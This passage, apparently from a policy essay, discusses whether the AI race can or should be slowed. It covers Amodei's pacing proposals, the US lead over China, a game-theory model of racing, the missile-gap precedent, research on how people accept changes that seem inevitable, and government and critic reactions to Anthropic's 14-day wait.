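Speed matters partly because people need time to find safeguards. Suppose AI becomes dangerous after METR's time horizon has doubled four more times, and engineers need 24 months to work out how to control it. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether danger begins at a particular horizon.

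| Doubling time | Time until AI is dangerous | With a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 26 months | 38 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 89 days | 12 months | 24 months |

At the slowest rate, engineers finish just in time without a delay. At the other two rates they finish too late, but an extra year would be enough. Amodei likewise thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But if safeguards took ten years, a year's delay would make little difference in any row.

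The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He calls the current models a "gold mine" for such research. This is a good argument for studying today's models before building better ones, but a weaker one against the earlier pause, because governments could have used the time to write laws and set up inspections, which take years to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard because they move so slowly.

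A country that slows down alone can do so only for as long as its lead lasts before it falls behind. On 26 September President Trump said the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the lead is about as long as the delay that Amodei wants. But Amodei also wants to keep the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making American models harder to steal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

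Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and persuade China that it is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. The disagreement is partly about how hard the technical problem is, since someone who expects it to take ten years to solve, rather than one, can't rely on a national lead and needs a treaty.

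### How expecting a race can start one

Beliefs about technology can also affect what people build. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. It could make governments see cooperation as weakness and caution as delay, and so help start a real race. A year earlier, Vladimir Putin had told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

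A simple game shows how this could happen. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the numbers measure how good each result is for the company choosing.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down. But suppose a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p. Slowing down is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The company should slow down only if

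4p > p + 2

which means that p must be above two-thirds. A company that is 80 percent sure of its rival will slow down, and one that is 50 percent sure will race, even though both want the same outcome. If everyone keeps hearing that nobody can stop the race, p may fall far enough to make it true.

If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and trust makes no difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to this game, the prisoner's dilemma. To change the outcome, someone has to change the payoffs, for example by fining companies that race.

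The game that best describes the AI race depends on what companies expect the winner to get. A company is in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks winning would make it rich and leave it safe, but it has no reason to race alone if it thinks uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner too. The warnings may therefore affect the race, since a manager who believed Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to be the first to build a superintelligence.

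Companies can also promise in advance to stop competing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a commitment in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. The promise could reduce the pressure on rivals, but OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

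The best-known case of a race based on a false belief is the missile gap. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence officials estimated that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that with better information the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

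The missile gap shows that a mistaken fear can lead to real weapons, which then give the other side something to fear. But it is an imperfect precedent for AI, because American officials overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas AI companies really are competing and can buy access to many of one another's models to test them.

People could still be wrong about what the winner would gain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when wars also depend on factories, energy and allies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that America's aggressive approach to the competition could provoke conflict with China and prevent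 an agreement on safety.

A defender of the race can answer that AI might also improve weapons and factories. If it does, the advantage would depend on how quickly a country put AI to use, and a lead of a few months in the best model might matter little.

### Accepting what seems certain

Psychologists have studied how people react to changes they expect to happen anyway. For *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost asked 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election how desirable they would find a victory by George W. Bush or Al Gore. They gave different people different estimates of each candidate's chances. Party supporters rated the opposing candidate more favourably when he seemed likelier to win, and their own candidate less favourably when he seemed likelier to lose. People who supported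 neither party did not show the effect. In a second experiment, 203 students reacted similarly to possible changes in their tuition fees.

Certainty may matter more than high probability. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the change would definitely happen, and others that it probably would but might still fail. Compared with people who read nothing about its chances, the first group supported the change more and the second opposed it more.

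If people react to AI as they did to the speed limit, telling them that it is inevitable could reduce their opposition, while telling them that it is very likely could increase it. But a speed limit is a definite rule with a date, and AI is a vague collection of products and forecasts. Later field studies by Laurin also found that attitudes changed more when a new rule or president arrived than while people were waiting. People might therefore keep resisting AI until it changed their own jobs, and only then start to find good things to say about it.

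Surveys suggest that many people feel they have little influence over AI. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the public, 59 percent said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, as did 46 percent of the experts. More than half of each group wanted more control. But the question was about people's own lives, so someone could feel powerless over an employer's software and still think that Congress could slow AI down.

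People can also feel powerless to stop a technology without approving of it. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, and its choice of questions may have affected the answers. But if the numbers are roughly right, hearing that superhuman AI is coming has not made most Americans want it.

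### How companies, critics and governments use the idea

In January 2026 Amodei called the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But he said in the same essay that the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling, a passage discussed in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September he wanted companies to slow down.

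In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices" of those who build and govern AI, and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One can consistently believe that AI will come and that people can decide how safely it comes. His reasons for rejecting a pause are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. But these are mostly reasons not to want a pause. Only the first is relevant to whether a pause is possible, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join it.

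Competition with China is the usual reason for thinking they would refuse. In an undated interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. Anthropic has also published a detailed argument that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in computing power. The company benefits from this argument because it is one of the American companies that would have to lead. That is a reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

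In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei's call for slower progress. He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because money and regulation determine how a technology develops. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's claim about money differs less from determinism than it seems to, since Dafoe's theory also relies on competition for wealth. The difference is that Karpf expects governments to be able to change what is profitable.

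The American government has mostly refused to try to slow AI development. When Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). After his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

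This is a refusal to slow down, which makes sense only if the country could slow down. Trump also reasoned that the United States was far ahead. A large lead is a good reason to expect to win a race, but it also makes a short delay less risky, because the country could wait several months and still be in front.

China's position is less clear. At the summit Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He did not promise to slow Chinese development, but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought agreements about AI were useless.

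David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, rejected the companies' claim that they were trapped. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he told them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as WYSO reported. He added that being careful was in their own interest, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. Sacks was right that a company can pause alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done that summer. But the letter's signers wanted a way for all the leading developers to slow down together. They may well need permission for that, because companies that agree among themselves to limit production can break competition law.

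### Is it an excuse?

Many critics think people talk about inevitability to avoid responsibility. The sociologist Sally Wyatt calls this "justificatory" determinism. A manager who says new technology makes redundancies unavoidable, for instance, doesn't have to defend them as a decision. An AI company can likewise say that somebody else would build the same system, and a politician can say that China leaves no choice.

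Allan Dafoe answers that people who want to change technology need an accurate view of what they can change. If they overestimate how much choice an individual company has, they may spend years persuading one firm to stop while its rivals take its customers and staff. They would do better to look for decisions that would last, such as those made by treaty or about the supply of advanced chips.

A claim can be convenient for the speaker and also correct. It is useful to ask how much the speaker could have done and what they would have given up by doing it. Anthropic invited outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but it could not limit the pace of the whole industry alone. It is less clear how far it could slow its own work before losing its position.

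In November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop, found this almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and AI of a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, whereas in September Amodei had hoped for a year or two. The real delay would be shorter than 84 days, because Anthropic's older models could continue the research during each wait.

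Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a "first small step". If Dafoe is right about competition, a company acting alone may not be able to go much further. But the theory doesn't imply that the limit is 14 days. Anthropic could make its case much stronger by publishing what it expects to lose by waiting one month, or three.
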